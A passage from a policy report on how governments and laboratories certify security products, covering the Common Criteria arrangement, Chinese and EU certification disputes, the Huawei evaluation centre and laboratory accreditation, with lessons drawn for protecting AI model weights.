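The committee said it aimed to raise the security of ordinary commercial products without making them much more expensive or delaying their release. It also wanted to stop governments from writing similar but incompatible requirements. Vendors shared this concern. Cisco, the network equipment maker, complained that it had to certify the same product in several places and recommended shared profiles as the remedy. According to atsec (2012), more than one government told the Paris conference that it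 was moving from evaluation assurance levels to the new profiles.

Another reason was that the same level did not mean the same thing for every kind of product. According to slides from CARDIS (2012), a smart-card research conference, EAL4 "may not mean quite the same thing" for a smart card and for a larger product. A card has a small, well-defined task, and laboratories had years of shared experience attacking them. An operating system is far larger, so evaluators have to choose which parts to examine closely. The slides describe the new policy as a "retreat to EAL2" for most products other than smart cards and payment terminals.

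The new policy may also have reflected distrust between members. A critic at the atsec laboratory inferred in *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) that some governments no longer trusted others' certificates at the levels they had previously accepted. The inference is plausible but rests more on the policy itself than on any government's admission. It also fits the official explanation, because a government that wanted more comparable results presumably thought the existing ones were not comparable enough.

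The rewrite took two years. *Updates from ICCC Include CCRA Revisions*, by the certification consultancy Corsec, reports that eight countries edited the text, between 10 and 14 joined the meetings held every two months, and the group went through 17 versions. All 26 members, including the two that had objected, ratified the final text on 8 September 2014 and gave vendors 36 months to recertify products under the old rules.

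| Certificate | Recognition under the 2000 text | Recognition under the 2014 text |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 or EAL2 | Full | Full |
| EAL3 or EAL4, without a collaborative profile | Full | Only as a lower-level certificate |
| Up to EAL4, under a collaborative profile | No such profiles existed | Full |
| EAL5 to EAL7, without a collaborative profile | No duty to recognise the higher level | Only as a lower-level certificate |

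The rule in Common Criteria's *Certified Products* limits how far countries must recognise each other's higher-level certificates. A country can still issue an EAL4 certificate without a collaborative protection profile, and another country can choose to accept it in full, but is not obliged to.

The cut was large, because evaluators at EAL2 do not need the source code and test only against an attacker rated Basic. For most products, then, 26 governments on mainly good terms would automatically accept one another's judgement only about the weakest attackers, whereas the upper tiers for model weights concern intelligence services.

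Collaborative profiles allow deeper recognition because they leave less to judgement. Governments, vendors and laboratories agree in advance what the product must do and how evaluators must test it, so a foreign government has less need to wonder what a laboratory meant by "sufficient". The participants build much of the trust that recognition requires while they write the profile, before anyone issues a certificate.

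### The case for keeping the higher levels

Critics of the cut thought the committee had left the underlying faults in place. Helmut Kurth, in atsec's *One year after the Vision Statement* (2013), supported the idea of collaborative profiles but argued that the arrangement did not specify what technical competence certification bodies and laboratories needed, and that it lacked detailed procedures for supervising them. He also thought the Common Criteria too subjective to support good profiles, and compared building on them to building a tower block with rotten bricks.

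Kurth had spent 18 months helping to write a profile for operating systems. The participants agreed fairly easily on what an operating system should do. Agreeing on how to check it was "hard to impossible", because their two example products had different customers, designs and development methods. When they discussed whether evaluators of an open-source product should be allowed to read its source code, one certification body's first reaction was that they should not, because this would make evaluations less comparable. Such a rule would make results consistent, but it would keep evaluators from using evidence that any attacker could download.

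Cost was another argument against cutting recognition to EAL2. A vendor whose certificate is recognised in many countries can spread the cost of evaluation over a large market. As atsec (2012) pointed out, a customer who wants an evaluation outside the arrangement has to pay the whole cost alone. The cut could therefore make thorough evaluations rarer, including for buyers who were happy with the old levels. This matters less for model weights, because a developer with a handful of data centres has no mass market over which to spread the cost.

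Part of Kurth's criticism is now out of date. He complained in August 2013 that no collaborative profile had appeared. The first came out in February 2015, for disk encryption, network devices and firewalls, and groups later finished others for databases, biometric systems and printers. The method works, at least for common products with many vendors. His point about supervision still stands. The members made the entry test easier and, apart from the choice of products, did not substantially change the periodic reviews, so they mostly solved the problem of trust by relying on each other for less. One reader of atsec's 2014 comparison objected to its title for this reason, writing that recognition had gone from medium and low assurance to only low assurance in practice.

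A collaborative profile for data centres that hold model weights would face some of the difficulties Kurth described. Developers' sites differ in design, and each government would want the tests to suit its own developers' sites. There are few developers, which might make agreement quicker but also means less shared experience of what makes a good test.

### Higher levels among fewer states

The European agreement developed differently. Its members, the Senior Officials Group for Information Systems Security (SOG-IS), extended it to Common Criteria certificates in 1999. SOG-IS (1999) required each country's certification scheme to be based on a law or an officially recognised administrative procedure, and any change of criteria to be approved unanimously by the management committee.

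The third version, SOG-IS (2010), defined technical domains, the types of product for which members could recognise higher levels. Membership alone was not enough for recognition at those levels, because a certification body also had to qualify separately for each domain. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, listed five bodies that had qualified for smart cards and similar devices, in France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. Finland, Italy, Norway and Sweden also belonged to SOG-IS but were not on that list.

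Smart cards suited this approach because the certification bodies shared a method of scoring attacks and their laboratories evaluated many similar chips. A disagreement over one card could lead to a clearer rule for the next. According to the CARDIS slides, the CCRA's new technical communities followed the model of the smart-card groups. But with 26 members, the CCRA could copy the groups' working method more easily than their close relations.

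SOG-IS is good evidence that states can recognise demanding certificates when they focus on one narrow type of product and admit only proven certifiers. But it is not evidence about rivals, because all its members were European states with long-standing ties and could share attack methods they would have kept from an adversary.

### Rivals on the membership list

Some of the 26 countries that ratified the 2014 text were on bad terms with each other. They included India and Pakistan, Greece and Turkey, and Israel and Malaysia, which had no diplomatic relations with each other. Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* now lists 36 countries, of which 18 issue certificates and 18 only accept them.

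New members and new certification bodies need unanimous consent, so some of these governments could have blocked a rival but did not. The management committee accepted India as an authorising member in August 2013, when Pakistan had a seat on the committee. Cyprus joined in August 2025, although Turkey, which did not recognise the Cypriot government, could have objected.

| Issues certificates | Only accepts certificates | Both in these roles | Whose objection could have prevented it |
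|---|---|---|---|
| India | Pakistan | Since 2013 | Pakistan's, to India's certification body |
| Malaysia | Israel | Since 2012 or earlier | That of whichever joined first |
| Turkey | Greece | Since 2012 or earlier | Greece's, to Turkey's membership |
| Qatar | Israel | Since 2023 | Israel's, to Qatar's membership |
| Turkey | Cyprus | Since 2025 | Turkey's, to Cyprus's membership |

These pairs are evidence that political hostility need not keep two states out of the same recognition arrangement, but in none of them is recognition mutual. Pakistan has undertaken to recognise Indian certificates but issues none for India to recognise. Before 2013 neither country issued certificates, so membership did not require either to rely on the other.

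The commitment also binds Pakistan to little. Its representative is the Ministry of Defence, which could decline an Indian certificate for any classified system. For other systems, the certificate would usually be at a low level, and Pakistani officials could buy a different product. No public record shows a Pakistani agency relying on an Indian certificate for anything important. There is better evidence that countries on good terms with India recognise its certificates. BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* lists India and Malaysia among the countries whose certificates Germany recognises.

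China and Russia did not sign the arrangement in 2000 or 2014, and neither is a member now. The arrangement's public news record, which runs to the end of 2025, contains no application from either country and no refusal. The record covers successful applications, so it might not show a government that made informal enquiries and gave up. To join now, either country would need the consent of the United States and its allies, and since June 2025 Russia would also need Ukraine's. To issue certificates, each would also have to let foreign certifiers, probably including some from intelligence or defence agencies, examine its certification body's files for up to two weeks.

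Kallberg (2012), in *The Common Criteria Meets Realpolitik*, named the militarisation of cyberspace as one obstacle to a global certification standard. The membership list is consistent with that view, since it includes countries with regional quarrels but neither of the United States' two main cyber adversaries.

Members that left or reduced their role officially cited practical reasons. Singapore withdrew in June 2015 because it could not staff its programme adequately. It returned a year later as a consuming member and began issuing recognised certificates in 2019. New Zealand gave up its authorising status, effective October 2021, because Australia had been doing most of the work in their joint scheme.

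The United Kingdom's change was more significant because it had helped to write the Common Criteria and was one of the five SOG-IS members qualified for smart cards. In October 2019 its National Cyber Security Centre announced that it had stopped issuing certificates. The centre argued that security also depends on how organisations design their systems, watch for threats and respond to them, and that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant. British vendors and buyers had shown little demand for the certificates. The United Kingdom still accepts other members' certificates and helps to write profiles.

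The public news record includes no case of a member being suspended or refusing another's certificates under Article 11. Some members may still distrust others' work without this becoming public. A refusal under Article 11 goes to the management committee, which has no duty under that article to publish it, and a doubtful buyer can avoid a dispute by choosing another supplier. A state that had agreed to keep its model weights in a rival's certified data centre would find it much harder to withdraw quietly.

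## Disputes over national certification schemes in China, Britain and the European Union, 2003 to 2026

The CCRA lets members refuse foreign certificates on certain grounds. Outside the arrangement, governments have had more freedom, and their national certification schemes have led to long disputes. Some were about technical content, such as which cipher a wireless network should use. Others were about who owns the supplier, where data is stored and who may read the source code. Rivals that could agree on how to protect model weights might still disagree about ownership and access, so it matters which of these disputes governments have managed to settle.

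### China's wireless standard

In 2003 the Chinese government decided that wireless equipment sold in China must use a national security standard called WAPI. Wi-Fi equipment elsewhere relied on an encryption scheme called WEP, which China's Ministry of Information Industries declared inadequate that November, according to the Consortium Standards Bulletin (2004). The rule took effect on 1 December 2003, and companies had until 1 June 2004 to comply.

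The ministry was right about WEP, which researchers had publicly broken in 2001. Foreign companies objected mainly to the terms of compliance. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, China had disclosed the WAPI encryption algorithm only to selected Chinese manufacturers, including Huawei and ZTE, and foreign vendors would have had to partner with them. A foreign company therefore could not examine the cipher for weaknesses or sell its equipment without a competitor's help.

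The United States took the matter to a joint trade commission led by cabinet members and a Chinese vice-premier. At the commission's April 2004 meeting, China agreed to suspend the requirement indefinitely and move towards a "technology neutral" approach, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative.

China then sought international approval for WAPI, submitting it to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in October 2005. It competed with 802.11i, the replacement for WEP that the IEEE, an American-based engineering body, had approved in 2004. The Dutch magazine Computable reports that 86% of ISO members supported 802.11i and 22% supported WAPI, with some backing both. Secrecy again counted against WAPI, according to Vumetric's *ISO rejects China's WAPI wireless security protocol* (2006). InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard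 Defeat* reports that a Chinese standards group alleged a "conspiracy" led by Intel and the IEEE and said it had 49 pieces of evidence that the IEEE had misled ISO members. The Chinese delegation walked out of the appeal meeting in June 2006, according to Route Fifty's *More WiFi* (2006), and China kept WAPI for domestic use.

Both sides had agreed throughout that WEP needed replacing. China published the WAPI cipher in 2006, and ISO included it in an international encryption standard in 2021 under the name SM4. Publication let foreign cryptographers evaluate the cipher themselves, although WAPI still failed.

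### Compulsory certification of security products

On 28 January 2008 China's quality-inspection administration and its Certification and Accreditation Administration (CNCA) announced compulsory certification for 13 types of information-security product. The list included firewalls, secure routers, smart-card operating systems, backup tools, secure databases and anti-spam software. Companies could not sell uncertified products on the list after 1 May 2009.

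Coleman's *China Demands Computer Encryption Codes From Cyber Security Firms* (2010) said that vendors would have to give the authorities complete details of how their products worked. For a security company, these details include source code, which could help a competitor copy the product or an intelligence service break into it. China Law & Practice's *Computer security rules stir debate* (2008) reports that the rules' lack of detail also worried the industry.

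A US diplomatic cable on the WikiLeaks (2008) site records China's defence of the scheme. At a meeting on 6 May 2008, an American official objected that no other country required such certification for commercial products. Liu Weijun, CNCA's chief technical supervisor, replied that information security was in China's economic, social and political interests. Liu added that China had correctly notified the World Trade Organization (WTO) and that the scheme followed international practice, like the safety mark China already required for many products.

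The comparison with international practice was partly fair, since Common Criteria evaluators also read source code at EAL4 and above. But a vendor that does not want to show its code to a Common Criteria laboratory can usually still sell to private customers, whereas the Chinese rule would have shut it out of the whole market.

In 2009 China postponed the scheme to May 2010 and restricted it to products supplied to the government, as CNCA confirmed to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Foreign governments had less reason to resist this version, because they also set security conditions for their own purchases. They also had little legal basis for a complaint, because China had not joined the WTO's agreement on government procurement.

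The compromise lasted about eight years. In June 2017 four Chinese agencies published a new catalogue of network products that needed certification before anyone could market them in China, according to Inside Privacy's *Chinese Authorities Release Catalog of Network and Cybersecurity Products*. The requirement came from China's new Cybersecurity Law and was separate from the security review of purchases for critical infrastructure. The catalogue now covers four kinds of network equipment and 34 kinds of security product, according to the EU SME Centre's *Are there other certification/license requirements for IT products?*.

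### The Multi-Level Protection Scheme

China also grades computer systems themselves. Under the Multi-Level Protection Scheme, each system has a level from one to five, based on the harm that damage to it would cause. The Ministry of Public Security and three other bodies set out the levels in measures issued in 2007.

| Level | Harm if the system is damaged |
|---|---|
| 1 | Harm to the rights of citizens or organisations, but not to public order, the public interest or national security |
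| 2 | Serious harm to those rights, or harm to public order or the public interest, but not to national security |
| 3 | Serious harm to public order or the public interest, or harm to national security |
| 4 | Especially serious harm to public order or the public interest, or serious harm to national security |
| 5 | Especially serious harm to national security |

The operator proposes a level for its system and, at level two or above, registers the system with the police. The 2007 measures require an assessment at least once a year at level three and every six months at level four. Their stated purpose, in Article 1, is to protect national security, social stability and the public interest, and to support the spread of information technology.

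These levels rank what a country could lose, unlike the attacker-based tiers proposed for model weights. Separate standards then list the protection needed. Two governments could honestly give the same AI model different levels if they saw different dangers in losing it.

Foreign suppliers objected to the rules for the upper levels. At level three and above, the 2007 measures require security products to come from Chinese companies and their key components to bear Chinese intellectual property. The measures also call for developers to declare that they have not deliberately left backdoors or malicious code. According to ECIPE, a Brussels think tank critical of such trade barriers, companies supplying these systems must also disclose source code and encryption keys.

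No negotiated settlement followed. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 gave the scheme a firmer legal basis, and new standards in 2019 extended it to cloud computing and industrial control systems. Grading information systems by importance attracted less criticism, and the US military had similarly matched Orange Book classes to the sensitivity of its data. Frontier model weights would probably belong at level three or above. At those levels, a foreign certificate for an access device would be of little use if the rules excluded the device's maker.

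### Approved cryptography in China and North America

China requires approval for much of the cryptography that businesses use. ECIPE cites reports that, in practice, only Chinese or Chinese-owned companies could obtain the necessary certification, which effectively kept foreign encryption products out of government contracts for smart cards, firewalls and secure databases.

China's Cryptography Law took effect in January 2020. 經貿法訊 (2021), a trade-law newsletter from Taiwan's National Chengchi University, quotes its first article, which lists the law's aims as regulating cryptography, promoting its development, protecting national security and the public interest, and safeguarding the rights of citizens and organisations. Article 21 promises equal treatment for foreign-invested companies, and Article 31 forbids officials to demand source code from cryptography companies or the bodies that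 test their products. On paper, these clauses answered two of the main foreign complaints, but Japan and the European Union still questioned the law's compatibility with WTO rules in November 2019. China has continued to expand the list of products it certifies. In 2025 it added cryptographic modules for industrial controllers and three other products, according to SESEC (2025), a European project that follows Chinese standards.

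The United States and Canada also restrict the cryptography their governments may use. Since 1995 they have jointly run a programme that validates cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that performs encryption, against the FIPS 140 standard. The standard has four levels, and the higher ones require more protection against physical tampering. US federal agencies must use validated modules when they encrypt sensitive but unclassified data. Foreign companies can apply, but their modules must use algorithms approved by the US government, which do not include the Chinese cipher SM4.

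The United States and China have little left to dispute about the design of cryptographic modules. The current version of the US standard, FIPS 140, adopts an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, and China's national requirements follow the same standard closely. Yet neither country accepts the other's validations. Each insists on its own algorithms and testers, so a company that wants to sell to both governments has to undergo two evaluations against similar requirements.

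### The Huawei evaluation centre

Britain tried to deal with distrust of the Chinese supplier Huawei by inspecting its products in unusual depth. Huawei equipment was already in British telephone networks when the company and the government set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury in November 2010. Huawei owned the centre and gave it source code to examine. The government chose the products and sponsored the vetting of the staff, who needed the same clearance as members of the British intelligence services. An oversight board, set up in 2014, had a chair from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, and a Huawei executive as deputy chair.

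The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes the arrangement in its tenth year. The centre had 39 staff and produced 30 reports in 2020, of which 24 examined single products and five examined whole network deployments. The accountancy firm Ernst & Young checked each year whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. In 2020 it found that six of nine requests for hardware had arrived late and that the letter giving the centre's managing director authority over money and staff had lapsed in December. The board judged that neither problem had compromised the centre's work. The audit did not cover the quality of the technical evaluations or who had access to the building and its computer systems.

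The HCSEC Oversight Board's confidence in Huawei's products fell as the inspections continued. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) advised that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2018 Annual Report* (2018) gave only "limited assurance" that the risks could be sufficiently mitigated in the long term. In 2019 the board reported further serious defects in Huawei's engineering but did not attribute them to interference by the Chinese state, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019).

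The centre could not always tell whether the code it had read was the code running in British networks. Developers turn source code into a binary, the file a machine runs, and small differences in this process can produce a different file. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* explains that the NCSC wanted the centre to be able to build the binary itself and show that it matched the installed one. By 2020 Huawei had achieved this for eight product builds, and it promised to do so for all official releases of its carrier products sold in Britain from that December. Data centre inspectors would face the same difficulty, because examining the software that protects model weights proves little unless they know the machines are running it.

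In 2020 Huawei repaired every vulnerability that the centre had reported and rewrote some of the code responsible for critical flaws in its broadband equipment. It also worked with operators to replace circuit boards that used an outdated operating system, though about a quarter of these still had to be dealt with at the end of the year. But the oversight board saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's software engineering. Its members, including those from Huawei, approved the report unanimously, so the company and the British government at least agreed on what the defects were.

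In May 2020 the United States tightened its restrictions on products made for Huawei with American technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) feared that the change would leave it and the centre that evaluated Huawei's equipment unable to give sufficient assurance about some future products. In July the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei equipment, and the government announced that Huawei would be removed from British 5G networks by 2027.

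Even a perfect inspection would have left much of the political argument unresolved. The centre could find flaws but could rarely tell why they were there, and a careless mistake can be as useful to an attacker as a planted one. Its findings about one version of a product also gave limited assurance about the next. Above all, British ministers had to decide whether the country should depend on a company that the Chinese government might put under pressure, and inspecting source code could not settle that. The inspections were still useful because they led to repairs that British networks needed regardless of who had made the equipment.

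### An industry scheme for Western and Chinese equipment

The mobile industry's Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS), run by the operators' association GSMA, applies the same tests to equipment makers of different nationalities. Independent auditors first examine how a manufacturer develops and maintains its products. A laboratory can then test a particular product, such as a base station, against the requirements that 3GPP, the mobile standards body, sets for that type of equipment. Ericsson, Nokia, Huawei and ZTE have undergone the audits.

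NESAS requires less of the parties than the Huawei centre did. Auditors check whether a company reviews its code and handles vulnerabilities properly, but no foreign government receives a standing right to study the source code. Operators and regulators can still reject equipment that passes. Huawei could therefore meet the same requirements as Ericsson while governments excluded it from their 5G networks. The scheme is good evidence that companies from rival states can accept the same technical requirements and audit, but weak evidence about mutual recognition, because no government has to rely on the result.

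Common Criteria laboratories in Europe have also evaluated Chinese products. A secure chip from the Chinese manufacturer CEC Huada held a certificate under the Dutch scheme from April 2020 to April 2025, according to *Comparing certificates* in the sec-certs database. In that case a European state certified the product itself, so it did not have to trust a Chinese certificate.

### Europe's product and cloud schemes

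The European Union's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 created a framework for certificates valid in every member state. The EU adopted the first scheme, EUCC, in 2024. It is based on the Common Criteria and took over much of the work of SOG-IS, the older agreement among European certifiers. Its two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", correspond to ranges of the Common Criteria levels for vulnerability analysis. The members already had shared methods and years of experience with them, and the certificates cover products whose security a laboratory can test.

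The scheme for cloud services, EUCS, has been far harder to agree on. Earlier drafts would have required cloud companies from outside the EU to set up joint ventures with European ones, according to ITPro's *EU lawmakers drop sovereignty requirements for cyber security labeling scheme*. Supporters wanted protection against foreign laws as well as foreign hackers. American law can oblige an American company to hand over data stored in Europe, however secure its servers are. France's national cloud scheme, SecNumCloud, already set conditions on ownership and location.

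According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), advocates of European cloud services argued that the conditions were crucial to protecting sensitive data and to Europe's strategic autonomy, while Microsoft, Amazon and Google answered that such criteria were subjective, did not improve security and might restrict access to the market. Member states were also divided. Both arguments have some force, because a rule on ownership does not make a server harder to break into but can reduce the risk that a foreign court or government will order the owner to open it.

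A 2024 draft of EUCS replaced the joint-venture requirement with a duty to disclose information such as where the company stores data. The dispute continued, and officials took EUCS off a meeting agenda that June. Agence Europe's *Adoption of European cybersecurity certification scheme remains uncertain* reports that the European Commission was then drafting guidance on how states could apply sovereignty requirements nationally. Eurosmart, a digital-security industry association, called for the return of a "High+" level with non-technical requirements in *EUCS and the Future of Cloud Certification*. A final draft was still pending in February 2026, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2* (2026).

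### The revision of the Cybersecurity Act

In January 2026 the Commission tried to break the deadlock by proposing a revision of the Cybersecurity Act under which certificates would cover only technical risks. A separate mechanism would deal with suppliers that foreign governments might influence. The Commission's *Cybersecurity package questions answers* adds that a planned law on cloud and AI would help to cover sovereignty, so work on EUCS could resume. DIGITAL SME, which represents small technology companies, complained that its members would still have no European certificate to show customers that their services were free of foreign control.

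The supplier mechanism depended heavily on nationality. In the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), high-risk suppliers include companies based in a country that poses cybersecurity concerns, and companies elsewhere controlled by that country, its companies or its nationals. Mobile operators would have up to 36 months to remove such suppliers' components from key parts of their networks. The mechanism was also not fully separate from certification, because certification bodies would not be allowed to certify 5G products from high-risk suppliers, even if the products met every technical requirement.

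The Council of the European Union's *Progress report* of 22 May 2026 records that European governments generally welcomed the proposal's changes to certification, although they questioned some deadlines and wanted a larger role. They had more serious concerns about the rules on suppliers, including how the EU would identify high-risk ones. Several also doubted that the EU had the legal power to act, since national security is largely a matter for member states. At a debate on 9 June, ministers called the supplier mechanism the most sensitive part of the text, according to Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*.

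China also objected. At the WTO in June 2026, it called on the EU to delete or substantially change the provisions on countries of concern, non-technical risks and high-risk suppliers, according to Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026). A Chinese trade-promotion body asked the EU to keep its rules technology-neutral and performance-oriented, according to 刘's *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs* (2026). The United States had asked China for technology neutrality in the WAPI dispute. Governments seem to favour purely technical criteria when their own companies face exclusion.

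By the end of November the member states had dropped the plan to designate whole countries, reportedly because they feared economic retaliation from China. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, reports that regulators would instead assess individual companies and keep the power to ban or remove dangerous equipment. Huawei could therefore still be excluded. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, criticised the change, suggesting that refusing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence. The new wording offended China less, but the governments had not agreed with China on which suppliers to trust.

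### Which disagreements were easier to settle

The table separates the technical questions in these disputes from the questions about ownership, location and access. It leaves out NESAS because it was not a dispute.

| Case | Technical content | Ownership, location or access |
|---|---|---|
| WAPI | ISO chose 802.11i; China kept WAPI at home | China suspended the mandate in 2004 and published the cipher in 2006 |
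| Compulsory certification | Not the main issue | Narrowed to government purchases in 2009; wider certification returned in 2017 |
| Multi-Level Protection Scheme | Not the main issue | No settlement |
| Cryptography | Similar requirements for modules; different approved ciphers | Formal promises to foreign companies; objections continued |
| Huawei centre | Agreement on defects and many repairs; no overall improvement in quality | Removal from 5G networks |
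| EUCC | Adopted in 2024 | Not the main issue |
| EUCS | Scheme still not adopted | Mostly moved to other laws |
| Cybersecurity Act revision | Changes to certification generally welcomed | Designation of countries dropped; company bans kept |

Technical disputes ended in agreement more often than disputes over ownership, location and access, although the agreement was usually partial. EUCC was the only case in which the governments involved adopted a complete scheme. When the dispute was over ownership, location or access, one side usually narrowed its demand, moved it to another law or excluded the supplier. The revision of the Cybersecurity Act offers the fairest comparison, because the same governments considered both kinds of question in the same months, and they found the technical one easier.

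There are only eight cases, and some classifications are debatable. A cipher is technical content, for example, but a government may insist on its own cipher because it distrusts foreign designers. The cases are also prominent because someone complained, so the sample probably omits many technical disagreements that engineers settled quietly.

WAPI is the main exception. The mandate was mostly about access, and China gave it up within five months of its taking effect, while the technical contest at ISO ended in a walkout. The United States had raised the mandate in high-level trade talks, where China had other interests to protect. Rivals may therefore be able to bargain over access to evidence about model weights too. But a government can later restore much of what it has conceded, as happened with the rules on security products.

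The Cybersecurity Act proposal suggests one design for a tier scheme, in which a certificate could cover only technical protection and each government could decide separately whether to trust the owner or the host country. This would work less well for model weights than for routers, because outsiders cannot verify the technical protection without the access that rivals dispute. Britain obtained Huawei's source code because Huawei wanted to sell equipment there. A developer that keeps its weights at home and wants nothing from the rival state would have much less reason to let that state's inspectors into its data centre.

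## Evaluation laboratories: accreditation, failures and exclusions, 2008 to 2026

A government that cannot send its own inspectors into a rival's data centre would have to rely on a laboratory's report. Accreditation is meant to make such reports credible to people who do not know the laboratory. Rivals already share this part of the certification chain, since American and Chinese accreditation bodies have worked to the same standards for years. But laboratories with good credentials have missed serious flaws, and since 2025 the United States has been rejecting accredited laboratories because of who owns them or where they are.

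### How a laboratory becomes accredited

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires them to work competently, impartially and consistently. Common Criteria evaluation laboratories normally need accreditation to it, as do laboratories that test radios, food or building materials.

A2LA, the American accreditation body, checks a laboratory's application and proposes an assessor. One assessor is usually enough for a laboratory that works in a single field. The laboratory sees the assessor's biography and can object to a conflict of interest. The assessor reads the laboratory's procedures, then visits to interview technicians, watch them carry out tests, follow the handling of samples and examine past records. The laboratory must correct any faults before a council of impartial reviewers decides whether to accredit it. A well-prepared applicant can finish in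 three to six months.

Laboratories must also meet A2LA's requirements for proficiency testing, in which several laboratories measure the same thing and compare their answers. This is a good check when a right answer exists, but it is less useful for security evaluation, where the most important result may be a weakness nobody has found yet.

Accreditation bodies assess one another. Visiting peers examine a body's files and accompany its assessors to a laboratory to see how the body judges laboratories. Shadow certification under the Common Criteria arrangement works on the same principle.

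### The worldwide agreement

Since November 2000, accreditation bodies have recognised each other's work under an arrangement run by the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). A2LA was one of the 28 original signatories. On 1 January 2026, a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), replaced ILAC and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which had covered the accreditation of certification bodies. It launched its own recognition arrangement the same day, according to Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026). Signatories must promote each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own, and A2LA says partners in more than 120 countries accept its accreditations.

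Regional groups do much of the supervision, and ILAC, the worldwide body, follows their decisions. In January 2023 ILAC suspended a Nepalese accreditation body because the Asia-Pacific group had done so, according to ILAC's *Signatory status of AERSSC, Nepal suspended*. The Common Criteria arrangement, by contrast, has no procedure for expelling a member.

China's national accreditation body, CNAS, had also long been an ILAC signatory, and one of its senior officials, Xiao Jianhua, chaired the IAF for several years. CNAS probably carried its status over to Global ACI, as A2LA did. American and Chinese bodies have therefore accepted each other as competent to assess laboratories while relations between their countries worsened. But the agreement binds only accreditation bodies, so a regulator can still refuse a laboratory that every signatory considers competent.

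Russia's state accreditation body, RusAccreditation, also belonged to the ILAC arrangement, and ILAC's *Signatory status* records an extension of its scope to inspection and proficiency testing. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, sanctions disrupted this cooperation. The American body ANAB ordered the organisations it accredits to halt all work under its accreditation in Russia and Belarus from 18 March (ANAB, 2022). The European Commission reminded European accreditation bodies that they had to comply with EU sanctions (*Recommendation to the EA in the context of the situation in Ukraine*, 2022). The IAF feared breaking sanctions law and damaging its reputation, so from 13 May it gave itself grounds to suspend or remove members (*Additional statement regarding sanctions relating to the situation in Ukraine*, 2022).

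It is unclear whether the IAF or ILAC later suspended RusAccreditation. None of these measures was based on a finding that Russian laboratories had become less accurate. Sanctions can also affect bodies in third countries. DAkkS, Germany's accreditation body, warned that US sanctions lists might apply to certification bodies that put the IAF logo on their certificates.

### What accreditation leaves untested

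An accredited laboratory has shown that it has suitable staff, equipment and procedures, but any particular report could still be wrong because the assessor watches only a sample of the work. A laboratory could also follow its procedures during the visit and neglect them afterwards.

Ownership and loyalty are even harder to assess. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to manage threats to their impartiality and keep clients' information confidential, but assessors are technical experts, not counter-intelligence officers. They can read a confidentiality policy and check that staff have signed it, but they cannot easily tell whether an intelligence service has asked an employee for copies of a client's information, or whether the law would let that employee refuse. A laboratory evaluating the security of model weights would learn how a site's defences work, so its ownership and loyalty matter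 at least as much as its technical skill.

### Laboratories paid by the vendor

The vendor normally chooses and pays the evaluation laboratory. A strict laboratory may therefore lose business to a lenient one, while the buyers and users who would suffer from a poor evaluation have no say in the choice.

*Thinking Inside the Box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) examined the results of this system in British payment terminals. The Cambridge researchers bought two widely used models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, that had both passed the payment industry's security evaluations. The terminals had sensors and meshes to detect tampering, but these did not fully protect the line that carried data between the card and the terminal. On the Ingenico, the researchers could reach this line with a bent paperclip through a compartment at the back. They could then record the card details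 and the PIN, which was enough to make a magnetic-stripe copy of the card and use it in countries that still accepted magnetic stripes.

The banks' trade association had described such terminals as "Common Criteria evaluated". A laboratory had examined them, but the official certification body had not reviewed its work or issued a certificate, so the phrase wrongly suggested certification. The researchers could not obtain the evaluation reports. They blamed the failures partly on the incentives of laboratories hired by vendors, and partly on evaluators who had checked each protective measure without considering how the measures worked together.

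Ingenico replied that the attack required specialist knowledge, would be hard to repeat on a large scale and ignored the banks' fraud detection systems. These points affect how much money criminals would have stolen, but do not explain why the evaluations missed the exposed line. The study is strong evidence that two approved products were weak, but weaker evidence that the result depended on who paid the laboratories. The evaluators may have overlooked the problem for other reasons, and two terminals are too few to show that laboratories paid by someone else would have done better.

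If a government paid the laboratory, rather than the developer of the model weights, the developer could no longer choose a lenient one. This would help less between rival states, because the government might also want a good rating.

### Two flaws in certified chips

Laboratories have also missed flaws in smart-card chips, the type of product they know best. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, described a flaw, known as ROCA, in a software library by the German chipmaker Infineon. The library generated keys for RSA, an encryption method whose security depends on the difficulty of finding two large secret prime numbers from their product. To save time, it built each prime in the form

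p = k × M + (65537^a mod M),

where M is the product of many small primes and only k and a vary. Far fewer primes have this form than an attacker would normally have to consider. The researchers could recognise a vulnerable key from its public half alone. They estimated that recovering the secret half would take at most about three months on one processor core for a 1,024-bit key, and 100 years for a 2,048-bit key. An attacker can divide the work among thousands of cores, so even the second figure was affordable for a well-funded group.

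The flaw had been present since at least 2012 in products that included chips certified at EAL5 with additional requirements. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 identity cards. The researchers had found the pattern by studying many keys, without seeing the library's source code.

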